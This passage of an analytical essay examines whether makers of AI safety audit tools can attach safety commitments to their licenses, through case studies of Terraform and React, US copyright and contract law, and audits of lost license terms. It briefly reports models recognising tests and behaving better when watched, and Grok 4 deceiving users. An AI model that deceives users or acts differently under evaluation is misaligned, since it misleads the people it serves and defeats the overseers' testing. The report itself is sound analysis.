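| Free rival of equal quality | $10 million | $0 |

The tool's advantage over the next best option matters more here than its total value. An excellent audit program gives its maker almost no bargaining power if another excellent one is free. If coding agents make rebuilding the tool cheaper, they raise *S* and so lower the limit further.

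The cost of the commitment varies much more between labs. A lab that already publishes a framework might need only a few hours of a lawyer's time. For a lab without one, writing one is a small part of the cost. Suppose the lab sees a 5 percent chance that the framework will one day delay a product and cost the lab $100 million in sales. The expected cost is $5 million, more than the limit in every row of the table except the first.

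The proposal's main economic weakness seems to be that a tool's value depends largely on engineers' salaries, while a commitment that could delay a release costs the lab a share of the revenue from that release.

### The effect on safety

A tool maker that wants safer AI also has to consider the labs that refuse. The fair comparison is with giving the tool to everyone unconditionally. Compared with that, the condition helps when a lab changes its conduct to get the tool, and does harm when a lab refuses and tests its models less well as a result. It makes no difference at labs that would have met the condition anyway.

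In an illustrative case, ten labs would all use the tool if it were free. Under the condition, four accept and six refuse. Three of the four already had frameworks, so only one lab changes its conduct. The tool maker could truthfully announce that four labs had signed, although the safety benefit comes from only one of them.

If one lab changes its conduct and adds 5 units of safety, while six others refuse and lose 2 each by going without the tool, the condition reduces safety by 7 units (5 − 12 = −7). To break even, one lab's change would have to be worth six times the loss from one refusal.

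| Illustrative case | Gain | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab changes, six go without | 1 × 5 = 5 | 6 × 2 = 12 | −7 |
| Three labs change, six go without | 3 × 5 = 15 | 6 × 2 = 12 | +3 |
| One lab changes a little, six use a good free rival | 1 × 1 = 1 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | −0.2 |

The last row shows why free rival tools don't solve the problem. Refusals do almost no harm because the six labs can test with something almost as good, but labs will also accept only a weaker commitment, so the condition achieves less. Labs could accept a stronger commitment to get a tool with no substitute, but each refusal would then do more damage.

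The losses would depend on which labs refuse. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a ranking of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. A condition strict enough to exclude the lowest-ranked companies would deny the tool to the labs where outsiders most want it used. Those labs could then miss problems like the one xAI discovered, that Grok had become easier to misuse through an operator's instructions.

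The labs most likely to accept are already making commitments without getting any tool in return. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. If an audit tool's license required outside evaluation, the accord's signatories could comply by doing what they had already promised.

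The losses are smaller than the ten-lab case suggests because a refusing lab might keep using its older tests, and outsiders can audit any publicly available model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared models from several developers and found that xAI's Grok 4 deceived users at an elevated rate. This did not require xAI's agreement. However, outsiders can usually test a model only after its release, when the developer has fewer chances to fix it.

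### Terraform and the companies that paid for a fork

The model can be tested on software whose owners made the license more restrictive. HashiCorp's Terraform is a tool that automatically sets up servers and other cloud resources that engineers describe in text files. On August 10, 2023, HashiCorp announced that it would move its products from the Mozilla Public License, an open source license, to the more restrictive Business Source License (Edge, 2023). The company's chief technology officer, Armon Dadgar, blamed vendors that profited from open source projects without contributing much back, according to the news site The Stack.

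HashiCorp's license change affected few users directly. *HashiCorp's New Licensing* (Mitchell, 2023) showed that the new license restricted only production use in competing products and services. Each release would return to the Mozilla license after four years.

*C* was therefore close to zero for an ordinary company that used Terraform to run its own servers, but it could equal the value of the whole business for a company that sold a competing service based on Terraform. The model predicts that most users would stay with Terraform and that the competitors would pay for a substitute.

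More than 300 companies and individuals called the change a "poison pill", and in September the Linux Foundation (2023) launched OpenTofu, a fork (an independently developed copy) of the last open source version. Its backers promised at least 18 full-time developers for at least five years. That is at least 90 years of work, or about $18 million at an assumed $200,000 a year. A small competitor might not have been able to afford this alone, but several could share the cost.

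Most of HashiCorp's customers don't seem to have moved to OpenTofu. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 140 companies as moving within six weeks, but the Linux Foundation announced pledges of support, which are weaker evidence than switches. A year after the license change, TechTarget's *OpenTofu, OpenBao reach milestones post-HashiCorp BSL* found no visible effect on HashiCorp's growth, with quarterly revenue up 15 percent from a year earlier, to $165.1 million. The analyst Andi Mann saw decent adoption among smaller firms committed to open source but no rush of large businesses. OpenTofu's maintainers came mainly from Spacelift and Env0, two of HashiCorp's competitors.

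Some users refused on principle. Matt Gowie, who runs the consulting firm Masterpoint, told TechTarget that he felt "a sense of betrayal" because he and others had contributed to Terraform when it was open source. All but one of his firm's roughly eight client projects that year used OpenTofu. The license probably cost his firm little, so *C* has to include resentment as well as legal and commercial costs.

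The Terraform case is somewhat encouraging for a safety tool maker, because most users tolerated terms that didn't affect them. But it also shows a problem with requiring a framework only from the largest developers. They could most easily pay for a substitute, and if they released it openly, it would be free for everyone else too. If the condition applied from the tool's first release, they would have a harder start than OpenTofu, which could build on a version of Terraform released before the terms changed.

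### React and a clause that few people would trigger

React, Facebook's library for building web pages, shows that companies may refuse a condition even when they expect to lose very little by accepting it. From 2014, Facebook released React under a permissive license with a separate patent grant. A company lost that grant if it sued Facebook over a patent, even one unrelated to React. Most users would never bring such a suit.

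In July 2017 the Apache Software Foundation, which had banned the JSON license the year before, told its projects not to include code under these terms. Facebook at first declined to change them. In September Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of WordPress, announced that the project would rewrite its new editor with a library other than React. He didn't think the clause was especially bad, but he was unwilling to pass it on to the many websites that run on WordPress. About a week later, Facebook said it would move React to the MIT license.

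Facebook's Adam Wolff said the company still believed in the old license but had failed to convince the community. He acknowledged that many teams had already looked for an alternative, and he didn't expect to win them back.

React was very popular, so *V* was high, but *S* was also high because WordPress could choose among several other libraries that did similar work. WordPress's main burden was having to explain the clause to everyone who used its software, whether or not the clause would ever affect them. Facebook also wanted wide adoption, which weakened its bargaining position. A nonprofit that wants every lab to run its audit program would find it just as hard to keep its condition if a large user threatened to leave.

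Companies do accept narrower versions of the clause. NVIDIA's Nemotron license also ends for users who sue, but only if they sue over the licensed work, whereas Facebook's clause covered a company's patent disputes with Facebook generally. Like Facebook's clause, a framework requirement would affect a lab's business well beyond the tool, so the React case may be a better guide to how lawyers would respond.

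### How safety tools differ

Safety tools become outdated faster than Terraform or React. Anthropic explains in its introduction to Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, that an evaluation can end up in the training data of new models, or models can become so capable that it no longer measures anything useful. Models can also recognize that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. In Petri's January 2026 update, Anthropic rewrote the existing scenarios, added 70 more and introduced a filter for unrealistic details. The rewrites and the filter together produced a median drop of 47.3 percent in signs that Claude models knew they were being tested.

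An old free copy of an audit tool may therefore lose much of its value within a year or two, while an old copy of React would still display web pages. This helps a tool maker whose updates are hard to reproduce, because *S* falls whenever the substitute goes out of date. A tool that depends on data shared among its users has a similar advantage. But the aging of old copies helps only if nobody else keeps a free tool up to date, and Meridian Labs and AISI currently do.

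A lab can also release a model without auditing it, while a company that stops using Terraform still has to manage its servers somehow. A lab may not even want an audit, since the results can delay a release or embarrass it. A careless lab is therefore likely to have the lowest *V*, and it also has the highest *C*. Content classifiers are different, because a lab that runs a public chatbot needs to block some harmful content to keep its customers and stay within the law. It will usually want a good filter whether or not it cares about the wider risks of AI.

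Finally, much of the benefit of a safety test goes to people outside the lab. If an audit prevents a dangerous release, the public gains far more than the lab saved on engineering, but the lab has no reason to count that gain in *V*. A company that refused Terraform's terms mostly bore the consequences itself, whereas some of the consequences of refusing an audit tool would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

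### Would signing bring other benefits?

A defender of conditional licensing could reply that signing benefits a lab more than this model implies. Signing might make the lab look more responsible to customers and recruits, and help it show a court that it had followed accepted practice. The lab would also share a standard with other labs. If these benefits raise *V*, labs will accept more demanding commitments.

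The reply is right about acceptance, but the offer's effect depends on whether a benefit comes from the commitment or from the tool. Suppose, again for illustration, that the reputational benefit of publishing a framework is worth $2 million to a lab, and the tool is worth $1 million more than its best substitute. A lab would publish without the offer if the framework cost it less than $2 million, and would refuse even with the tool if the framework cost more than $3 million. The offer changes the decision only for labs with costs between $2 million and $3 million.

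Without the reputational benefit, the offer would change the decision for labs with costs between zero and $1 million. The benefit moves this range up but leaves its width at *V* − *S*. Reputation could thus usefully bring in labs that face more expensive commitments, but it could also increase the number of signatories that would have complied anyway.

If a published framework helps a lab defend itself in court, it does so whichever audit program the lab uses. The framework also gives plaintiffs and regulators a written promise to hold the lab to, so a cautious lawyer might consider it a legal risk.

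A shared standard is a more promising benefit to offer labs, because it comes from the tool itself. Apollo wanted other evaluators to converge on Inspect so that they could exchange tests and expertise, and it expected the benefits to grow as more developers joined. A trusted common audit would also let customers compare models from different labs. The licensor of such a tool could ask for a real commitment. But a condition keeps some labs out, which makes the standard less widely shared. Inspect and Petri already have many of the users that a new standard would need, and a lab can use them without promising anything.

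## Whether courts would uphold the conditions

Suppose an engineer at a lab downloads a nonprofit's audit program after clicking a button marked "I agree". The license allows the lab to copy and run the program provided that it publishes the results of every audit within 30 days of releasing the audited model. The lab audits a new model and releases it but never publishes the results.

Under US law, the nonprofit could argue that the lab infringed its copyright in the program, broke a contract, or both. The contract claim looks stronger, mainly because publishing test results has little to do with copying software.

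| | Copyright claim | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the nonprofit must prove | It owns the copyright, and the lab copied the program without permission | The lab agreed to the terms and broke them |
| Whom the claim can reach | Anyone who copies the program | Only those who agreed |
| Main difficulty | The promise isn't about copying | The nonprofit lost no money |
| What a court could order | Stop using the program and pay damages | Pay for proven losses, or perhaps publish the results |

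### Conditions and mere promises

Installing a program copies it, and most US courts consider loading it into memory to be copying too. The lab therefore needed the nonprofit's permission, and the copyright claim depends on whether the lab still had that permission after breaking its promise.

If a license makes publishing results a condition, a lab that keeps its results secret is copying the program without a license. If publishing is only a covenant, meaning a promise made alongside the license, the lab has broken a contract but its copying is still licensed.

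*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the leading case on free software, concerned code for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen's project let anyone copy its files if they kept certain notices, such as the authors' names and a description of any changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without the notices. A federal appeals court held that the terms were "enforceable copyright conditions" (Henderson and Lemley, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2025). Jacobsen could therefore sue for copyright infringement even though he gave the code away.

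The nonprofit's license also uses the words "provided that", but *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) shows why the wording may not be enough. MDY sold a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft for players while they were away, and Blizzard's terms of use banned bots. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the term has a nexus, or close connection, with one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work. The ban on bots had no such connection, so players who used the bot broke their contract with Blizzard but didn't infringe its copyright, even though their computers were running its game. The court reasoned that without this requirement, a software company could turn any behavior it disliked into infringement.

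A promise to publish safety tests resembles Blizzard's ban on bots more than Jacobsen's notices. The notices governed how people copied and distributed the code, while the promise governs what a lab tells the public about a different product. A commitment to publish a company-wide framework has even less to do with copying.

The nonprofit could reply that users give the commitment in exchange for the tool, just as they would give payment. In a footnote to *MDY*, the court suggested that a user who keeps running a program without paying for it arguably does infringe, although paying, like making a commitment, isn't a form of copying. The court treated payment as a special case because it is so closely tied to commercial licensing. A judge might not extend that exception to a promise that brings the licensor no money, but the argument is fair when the nonprofit asks only for publication in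 return.

A termination clause would be more dependable. Courts generally let a licensor end a license after a serious breach, and any copying after termination infringes. The nonprofit's license could end if the lab published nothing within 30 days of a warning, a period similar to the GPL's cure period. The lab could then avoid a copyright claim by deleting the program, and its earlier audits would remain lawful. Deleting the program would do the lab little harm until it had another model to test.

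A requirement that the lab publish a framework before it gets the tool is easier to enforce, at least at the start, because the nonprofit can withhold the tool without going to court until the lab publishes the framework.

### What a court could order

If the copyright claim succeeded, the court would most naturally order the lab to stop using the program. It would have no reason in copyright law to make the lab publish its tests. Even an order to stop isn't automatic. When Jacobsen's case returned to the trial court, the judge refused him a preliminary injunction because he had not presented evidence of actual harm.

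A copyright owner can also claim its losses and the infringer's profits from the infringement, but a free tool has no lost sales, and a lab earns its money from its model rather than the tool. An owner who registered the copyright early enough can instead choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. An audit program would probably count as one work, and $150,000 is trivial for a large AI lab. Early registration also lets a court award legal fees, which may matter more to a small nonprofit than the damages.

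Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. The nonprofit wanted the public to learn about the model's dangers, but it lost no money when the lab stayed silent. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, a law firm's analysis of a suit over the source code in a television, describes the same problem for a plaintiff that wants to promote open source principles. Henderson and Lemley also expect losses from breaches of AI terms to be hard to prove.

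The best remedy for the nonprofit is specific performance, a court order that the lab do what it promised. Courts grant this mainly when money would be a poor substitute, so the difficulty of pricing secret test results helps the nonprofit. The judge also has to be able to tell whether the lab has obeyed, so a promise to "publish the score from each default test" would be easier to enforce than a promise to "be transparent about safety". A court would also be more willing to order a lab to release existing results than to carry out new audits, which somebody would have to supervise.

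The contract could also set the damages in advance. Courts enforce such a clause if the sum reasonably estimates the loss, but not if it is a penalty. The nonprofit might base the figure on what an outside evaluator would charge to repeat the unpublished audit, because a second audit would give the public roughly the information the lab withheld.

### Did the lab agree?

A contract claim requires an agreement. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Ninth Circuit treats online terms as binding if users must click to accept them, but not if the terms are only posted somewhere on the website. A notice near a button that continuing means accepting the terms falls in between. The nonprofit made the engineer click "I agree", so the lab couldn't easily deny having had a chance to read the license.

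The lab might argue instead that an engineer had no power to make this promise on its behalf. Companies generally expect engineers to accept ordinary software licenses, but it is unusual for one employee to commit a company to publishing safety results. The more a license demands of the whole company, the harder it is for the nonprofit to show that it reasonably relied on an engineer's click. Requiring an executive's signature would remove most of the doubt, but it would also prevent the quick downloads that make free tools popular.

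Someone might also pass the program on without its terms. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload AI models with the license changed or missing. If a second lab finds and runs a copy of the audit program that was re-uploaded this way, it has agreed to nothing, so the nonprofit has no contract claim against it. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court similarly found that Meta couldn't use its terms against a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in.

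The nonprofit would still have a copyright claim against the second lab. Without a license, that lab had no permission to copy the program at all, so it wouldn't matter whether publishing test results was a condition or a covenant. Even if the lab didn't know this, its innocence wouldn't be a defense to infringement, though it could reduce the damages.

### Preemption and copyright misuse

Even a clear agreement can fail if it interferes with federal copyright law. Contract law is state law, and Congress did not want states to create their own versions of copyright. A court that finds such interference will hold that the contract claim is preempted and refuse to enforce it. Henderson and Lemley explain that US appeals courts disagree about how broadly preemption applies.

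The Copyright Act expressly preempts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts ask whether a state-law claim requires proof of something extra that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit upheld a license that banned commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Under that approach, copyright law almost never preempts a contract.

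The Second Circuit has been less willing to enforce such terms. Genius, a website where fans write out song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it couldn't sue for copyright infringement. In 2022 the court threw out its contract claim because Genius was trying to control the copying of text, which copyright law already governs.

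Courts can also ask more broadly whether a contract undermines the purposes of copyright law. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge, William Alsup, blocked X from enforcing its terms of service against a company that copied public posts from its platform. X didn't own the posts, and Alsup thought X was setting up a "private copyright system" that would override other people's right to fair use. But he distinguished terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties.

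The promise to publish test results should survive all of these approaches, because it doesn't stop the lab from copying anything and it adds a duty that has no counterpart in copyright law. Its weak connection to copying hurts the nonprofit's copyright claim but protects its contract claim. A signed agreement would also help, because it would resemble the negotiated contracts that Alsup set aside.

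Henderson and Lemley reach a similar conclusion about restrictions on harmful uses, though they are less certain. They think courts are most likely to uphold highly specific terms that have little to do with copying, and least likely to uphold bans on building competing models. If other courts adopt Alsup's reasoning, it could threaten even some responsible-use terms.

A lab facing a copyright claim could also raise the defense of copyright misuse, which stops owners from using a copyright to control something it doesn't cover. In the case that established the defense for software, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), the license forbade customers to develop competing software for 99 years. The Fifth Circuit applied the defense in *Alcatel v. DGI* (1999) against a telephone equipment maker that licensed its software for use only with its own hardware. A rival had copied the software to make compatible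 cards, and the court found that the license gave the equipment maker indirect control over products it had no copyright in.

A lab could cite *Alcatel* to argue that the audit tool's license is copyright misuse, because the nonprofit makes demands about models in which it holds no copyright. The comparison is imperfect, since the telephone company was protecting its own sales and the nonprofit sells nothing that competes with the lab. A license would invite the defense far more directly if it forbade labs to write rival audit tools or required Vendrov and Kozak's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project. Either clause could also endanger the milder terms, because a court that finds misuse will not enforce the copyright until the owner ends the misuse.

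### Code, test data and model weights

The copyright claims above require the tool maker to own a copyright. Ownership is a safe assumption for a program that people wrote, but much less safe for a content classifier, whose most valuable part is its weights, the numbers set during training. Henderson and Lemley argue that US copyright law probably does not protect weights.

Henderson and Lemley's first reason is that US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office won't register material that a machine produced without creative input from a person, and it has compared a prompt to instructions given to a hired artist. They think the comparison also fits training. A developer chooses the data and the method, but an automated and partly random process sets the model's billions of weights.

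Henderson and Lemley also point out that copyright doesn't cover procedures, systems or methods of operation, and that weights work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, although hardly anyone can read it. But Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different, because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote and weights aren't.

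Developers could look for protection elsewhere, but the article finds difficulties with each alternative:

- A developer might claim the weights as a compilation of the training data. It rarely owns that data, though, and gathering everything available on the internet involves little creative selection.
- The software that runs a model probably is protected, but most models work with several interchangeable programs, so a user can simply choose another.
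- Laws against hacking and against breaking digital locks don't fit a file that the developer has published for anyone to download.

If this is right, the usual mechanism of an open license does not work for weights, because a licensor can't threaten to withdraw a permission that users never needed. The licensor can still rely on contract, but only against people who agreed to the terms, and most open-weight licenses encourage users to pass the model on. Henderson and Lemley conclude that many responsible-use restrictions on open models are probably unenforceable. They knew of no developer that had sued to enforce such terms, despite many violations.

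The article also explains why the developers may prefer not to enforce their own terms in court. Many of them trained their models on material collected from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms. A company that argued for strict enforcement could lose more in lawsuits brought against it than it won in its own. A nonprofit that makes audit tools has no such conflict and would be a more sympathetic party.

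Henderson and Lemley partly welcome the prospect that courts may not enforce such terms. They worry that broad terms deter honest researchers while bad actors ignore them, and they give the example of Llama 3.2's ban on circumventing safety measures, which has no exception for safety research. They would prefer that legislatures decide which uses of AI are wrong. But they acknowledge that if the terms are unenforceable, developers lose one of their few means of controlling misuse.

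#### How strong is the argument?

No court has ruled on whether a developer owns a copyright in its model's weights. The argument that the weights have no human author is strongest for a large general-purpose model, because no person could have foreseen most of their values. It is somewhat weaker for a small classifier trained on examples that experts wrote and selected one by one. Human judgment shapes more of that model, although nobody chooses the weights themselves.

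A better reason to disagree with Henderson and Lemley is the practical effect of license terms. They concede that a corporate user may obey a doubtful term just to avoid an expensive lawsuit. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, calls licensing "the threshold issue" with open-weight models and warns that the terms may require much more than keeping notices. Companies that take such advice will treat the terms as binding until a court rules otherwise. For a safety condition, this effect extends only to labs that are already cautious.

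Later rulings have tended to support the requirement of a human author but have not settled the question about weights. In 2025 a federal appeals court affirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture, that a machine can't be the author of a copyrighted work.

Two European courts have reached different conclusions on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights group, a Munich court decided that it can. The judges treated a song lyric as copied once it was in the model's parameters, though the ruling was not final, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) analyzes an English case in which the High Court held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an "infringing copy" because they didn't store the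 pictures used in training.

These rulings concern other people's rights in a model rather than the developer's own, but the Munich approach could help some tool makers. Henderson and Lemley consider a developer that writes its own training text, lets the model memorize it and then claims that copying the weights copies the text. They doubt that an AI company would dare to argue this while denying it in lawsuits brought by authors. A nonprofit that wrote its classifier's training examples might not face such lawsuits, but it would still have to prove that the model had memorized the examples.

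| Part of a safety tool | Likely US copyright status | What this means for a license condition |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by people | Protected | The maker can refuse permission to anyone |
| Code written by an AI assistant | Doubtful, apart from what people added or arranged | Others may be free to copy parts of it |
| Test scenarios written by experts | The text is mostly protected, but the ideas aren't | Labs may write their own versions of the same tests |
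| Weights of a classifier | Doubtful | The maker must rely on contract |

AI-written code could become a serious problem for audit tools. Under the Copyright Office's guidance, anyone registering a work must disclaim the parts a machine generated. A nonprofit that lets a coding assistant write most of its program may therefore own much less of it than it thinks. The nonprofit would be wise to keep a record of what its programmers wrote themselves.

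### Who may sue

The lawyer Pamela Chestek sees the law as more permissive. In February 2024, someone on an Open Source Initiative mailing list asked for a document showing that ethical clauses are unenforceable. Chestek (2024), in *documentation on un-enforceability of ethical licenses*, replied that she doubted one existed, at least for US law. She wrote that parties may put ethics terms in a license if they like, and that American courts rarely refuse to enforce a contract except in cases such as an agreement to commit a crime, grossly unfair terms or a promise nobody could keep.

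Chestek sees the difficulty as practical, because normally only the licensor can bring the case. She asked whether licensors were really going to become "the ethics police of the world".

Her view conflicts less with Henderson and Lemley's than it seems to. She was writing about what two parties may agree on, while Henderson and Lemley mostly doubt that AI companies own what they license or have a real agreement with the people they want to stop. A signed contract over human-written code avoids both doubts. Enforcement is also easier for an audit tool than for a popular code library, since few companies train advanced models and a missing report is easy to spot. The nonprofit would still need the money to sue a company with far more lawyers.

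One way around this is to let other people sue. Contract law sometimes allows this for third-party beneficiaries, people whom the parties meant the promise to benefit. The Hippocratic License 3.0 is written to give victims their own right to sue. Chestek adds that outsiders can enforce a contract only to the extent that it affects their own interests, so a member of the public with a general concern about AI might not qualify.

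#### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

A California case may soon clarify how this works for software licenses. Vizio's smart TVs run on Linux, which is licensed under version 2 of the GPL. The license requires companies that distribute the program to make its source code available. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that promotes free software, bought a Vizio TV in 2018 and asked for the code. It considered Vizio's answers inadequate, and PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* reports six failed submissions from the company. In October 2021 the Conservancy sued as a customer, seeking the source code but no money.

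The claim closely resembles the one over the audit tool, because both concern a promise to publish something in return for free software. Vizio argued that federal copyright law preempts the claim and that the GPL gives outsiders no rights. The Software Freedom Conservancy explains that a federal court had already rejected the preemption argument, but that this ruling didn't bind the state court, so Vizio could raise the argument again. On December 29, 2023, the state judge denied Vizio's motion for summary judgment, a request to end the case without a trial.

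In December 2025 the next judge, Sandy Leal, tentatively sided with the Conservancy after both parties asked for rulings before trial, according to FOSS Force's *Judge Signals Win for Software Freedom Conservancy in Vizio GPL Case* (2025). On December 23 Leal ruled for Vizio on a narrower question, holding that the company did not have to supply everything a customer would need to reinstall modified software and keep the TV working properly.

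Baker Botts takes that ruling to mean that a manufacturer may lock its devices under version 2 of the GPL, and notes that version 3 expressly requires installation information. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) objects that nobody had claimed the TV must keep working properly. The Conservancy still maintains that customers are entitled to the scripts used to install the software.

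The ruling gives tool makers reason to write out every duty they care about. A promise to "publish safety tests" might not oblige a lab to release the prompts or explain how to repeat the tests. The lab could publish a table of scores and argue that it had kept its promise.

The trial has moved more than once. DLA Piper (2026) expected it to start on January 12, 2026. Kühn (2026) recounts in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* that Leal postponed a January 8 hearing about an hour before it was due to start and took the trial off the calendar. On February 17, Leal ruled that a jury must decide both of the Conservancy's claims, so the tentative ruling did not become a final win.

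The first claim is that anyone who buys a product containing GPL software may demand the source code. Leal found that the law was unsettled and that the evidence about the license's purpose was disputed. The second claim is that Vizio promised the source code directly to the Conservancy. A menu on the TVs offered the code on request, and the Conservancy alleges that one of its employees accepted the offer through customer support. The parties disagree about who made the request and when.

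The court then set the trial for August 10, 2026. The Software Freedom Conservancy now lists the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026". No verdict was public by early December.

If the Conservancy wins on its first claim, nonprofits will have a good argument that people who use a lab's products can enforce the lab's promises about those products. A loss would matter less for a new license than for the GPL. The dispute arose because the GPL doesn't state clearly whether customers may sue, whereas a tool maker can name the beneficiaries in a sentence. It might choose independent safety researchers, who have an obvious use for the test results and some of whom could tell whether a report is complete.

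The second claim could matter even without a license. Baker Botts warns that an offer in a menu or a support message may create a separate contractual duty. If a lab's website promised its audit results to any customer who asked, a customer might be able to enforce that promise. A statement that the lab "intends to publish" its tests would be a much weaker basis for a claim, because it doesn't offer anyone anything.

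### Laws that affect license terms

California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors to embed hidden markings in generated images, video and audio, so that people can trace where the content came from. If a developer licenses its system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the marking feature working. Henderson and Lemley quote the enforcement rule, which requires a developer to revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the feature. The licensee must then stop using the system.

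An amendment delayed the Act's effective date from January 1, 2026, to August 2, 2026. A developer that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can also ask a court to stop a licensee that keeps using the system after losing its license.

This solves several of the nonprofit's problems. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute, so it shouldn't matter whether anybody owns a copyright in the weights. Public lawyers bring the case, and they don't have to prove a financial loss. The breach is also a specific technical fact. But the duty to revoke begins only when the developer knows about the change, so the developer has little reason to look for one. Henderson and Lemley also mention widespread doubt about whether such markings can reliably identify AI-generated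 content.

The Act neither requires anyone to publish safety tests nor gives a nonprofit the power to demand them. It is most useful as a model for a legislature that wants to support conditional licenses, because it combines a precise duty with a deadline and a public enforcer.

European law affects these licenses differently, by easing some duties for free and open-source releases. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt if it publishes the weights and other key information under a license that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", the category for the most capable ones.

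A developer can lose this advantage by restricting how its model is used. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treated a ban on commercial use or a limit based on the number of users as incompatible with the exemption, but left some room for proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. A responsible AI license that prohibits a short list of dangerous uses might therefore qualify. A license open only to companies that have published a safety framework would have a much weaker case, because it excludes users for reasons unrelated to how they use the model.

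Most audit programs and narrow classifiers aren't general-purpose models, so their makers wouldn't have to provide that documentation anyway. A different exemption could matter more to them. The AI Act requires a company that supplies tools or components for a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, to agree in writing with the system's developer on the information and technical help it will provide. Suppliers that offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source license are exempt. A nonprofit that made a safety commitment a condition of using its audit program would probably lose this exemption, and could have to provide technical help to the companies it had asked for the commitment.

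## What happens when terms are broken

Enforcing a license, even one that courts would uphold, depends on someone noticing a breach and acting on it. AI license terms are often lost before they reach the people they are meant to bind, and the developers who wrote them have almost never sued to enforce them.

### How terms disappear

License laundering is the loss or replacement of license obligations as a work moves through data sets, models and applications. In July 2026, Jewitt and colleagues published a study of 232,270 chains, each linking a data set, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model.

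They took the links between data sets and models from Hugging Face, where uploaders can list what they trained on. They found the applications by searching public GitHub code for each model's name and checking that the program loads the model. They then sorted the license labels into groups such as permissive, copyleft and machine-learning licenses (which include OpenRAIL and Llama's license). A license "survived" a step if the next work in the chain had a label from the same group. They measured survival on the 87,639 chains in which all three works had a recognizable license.

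Machine-learning license labels survived 55.8 percent of the steps from data set to model, but only 4.2 percent of the steps from model to application. Most of the applications that dropped such a label had a permissive one instead. Permissive labels survived the entire chain 95.1 percent of the time. StarCoder's label did no better than the rest, even though the license's drafters had tested their clauses against real commercial contracts. Of the 321 applications with a known license, 314 had dropped StarCoder's label.

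Copyleft licenses did much better at the last step, surviving 39 percent of the time. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had tools for tracking copyleft code for decades, but have nothing comparable to warn them about a ban on medical advice. They suspect that developers who find terms they can't satisfy label their own work as permissive or leave it unlabeled. Many developers may also never have read the model's license.

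The same group had already done two related audits. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) compared the licenses of popular models with those of the GitHub projects that used them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues judged that 35.5 percent of the links between a model and a project broke the model's license. Only 0.4 percent of machine-learning licenses carried over from model to project. This figure isn't directly comparable with the later 4.2 percent, because the 2026 study used a different sample and left out works without a recognizable license.

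The other audit suggests that the problem extends to permissive licenses. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether works labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause came with the documents that these licenses require. The full license text was missing from 95.8 percent of the models. Among 462 works from 15 of the best-known organizations on Hugging Face, only seven had both the text and a copyright notice. Where a model had both, only 5.75 percent of the links to applications preserved its notice. If developers often fail to include one required text file, we can't expect them to notice a more demanding license just because it is attached.

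### Is a missing label a breach?

All three audits examined labels and license files, but not what people did with the models. An application might drop StarCoder's label and be a harmless plug-in for a code editor, or keep the label and give medical advice.

A missing label isn't always a breach of the license either. The searches found applications by looking for code that loads a model by name. Such a program often contains no copy of the model and downloads it from Hugging Face, which still displays the original license. The programmer's MIT label may then cover only the programmer's own code. But if the application includes the model or offers it to the public through a website, licenses like StarCoder's treat that as distribution, so the missing label may be a breach.

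The conflict rate in the 2025 audit depended heavily on this point. Jewitt and colleagues judged 35.5 percent of links to be in conflict under their own rules, but only 3.2 percent of the same links when they used the European Commission's license-checking tool. Their rules require an application to include the terms of a machine-learning license even if its code is under another license, and the Commission's tool has no such rule. Moves from a machine-learning license to a permissive one accounted for 84.9 percent of the conflicts they found.

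The high survival of permissive licenses also needs to be compared with how common those licenses are anyway. In the 2025 audit, 90.6 percent of the licenses on GitHub projects were permissive, so a permissive label would appear to survive about nine times in ten even if programmers chose their licenses without looking at the model's.

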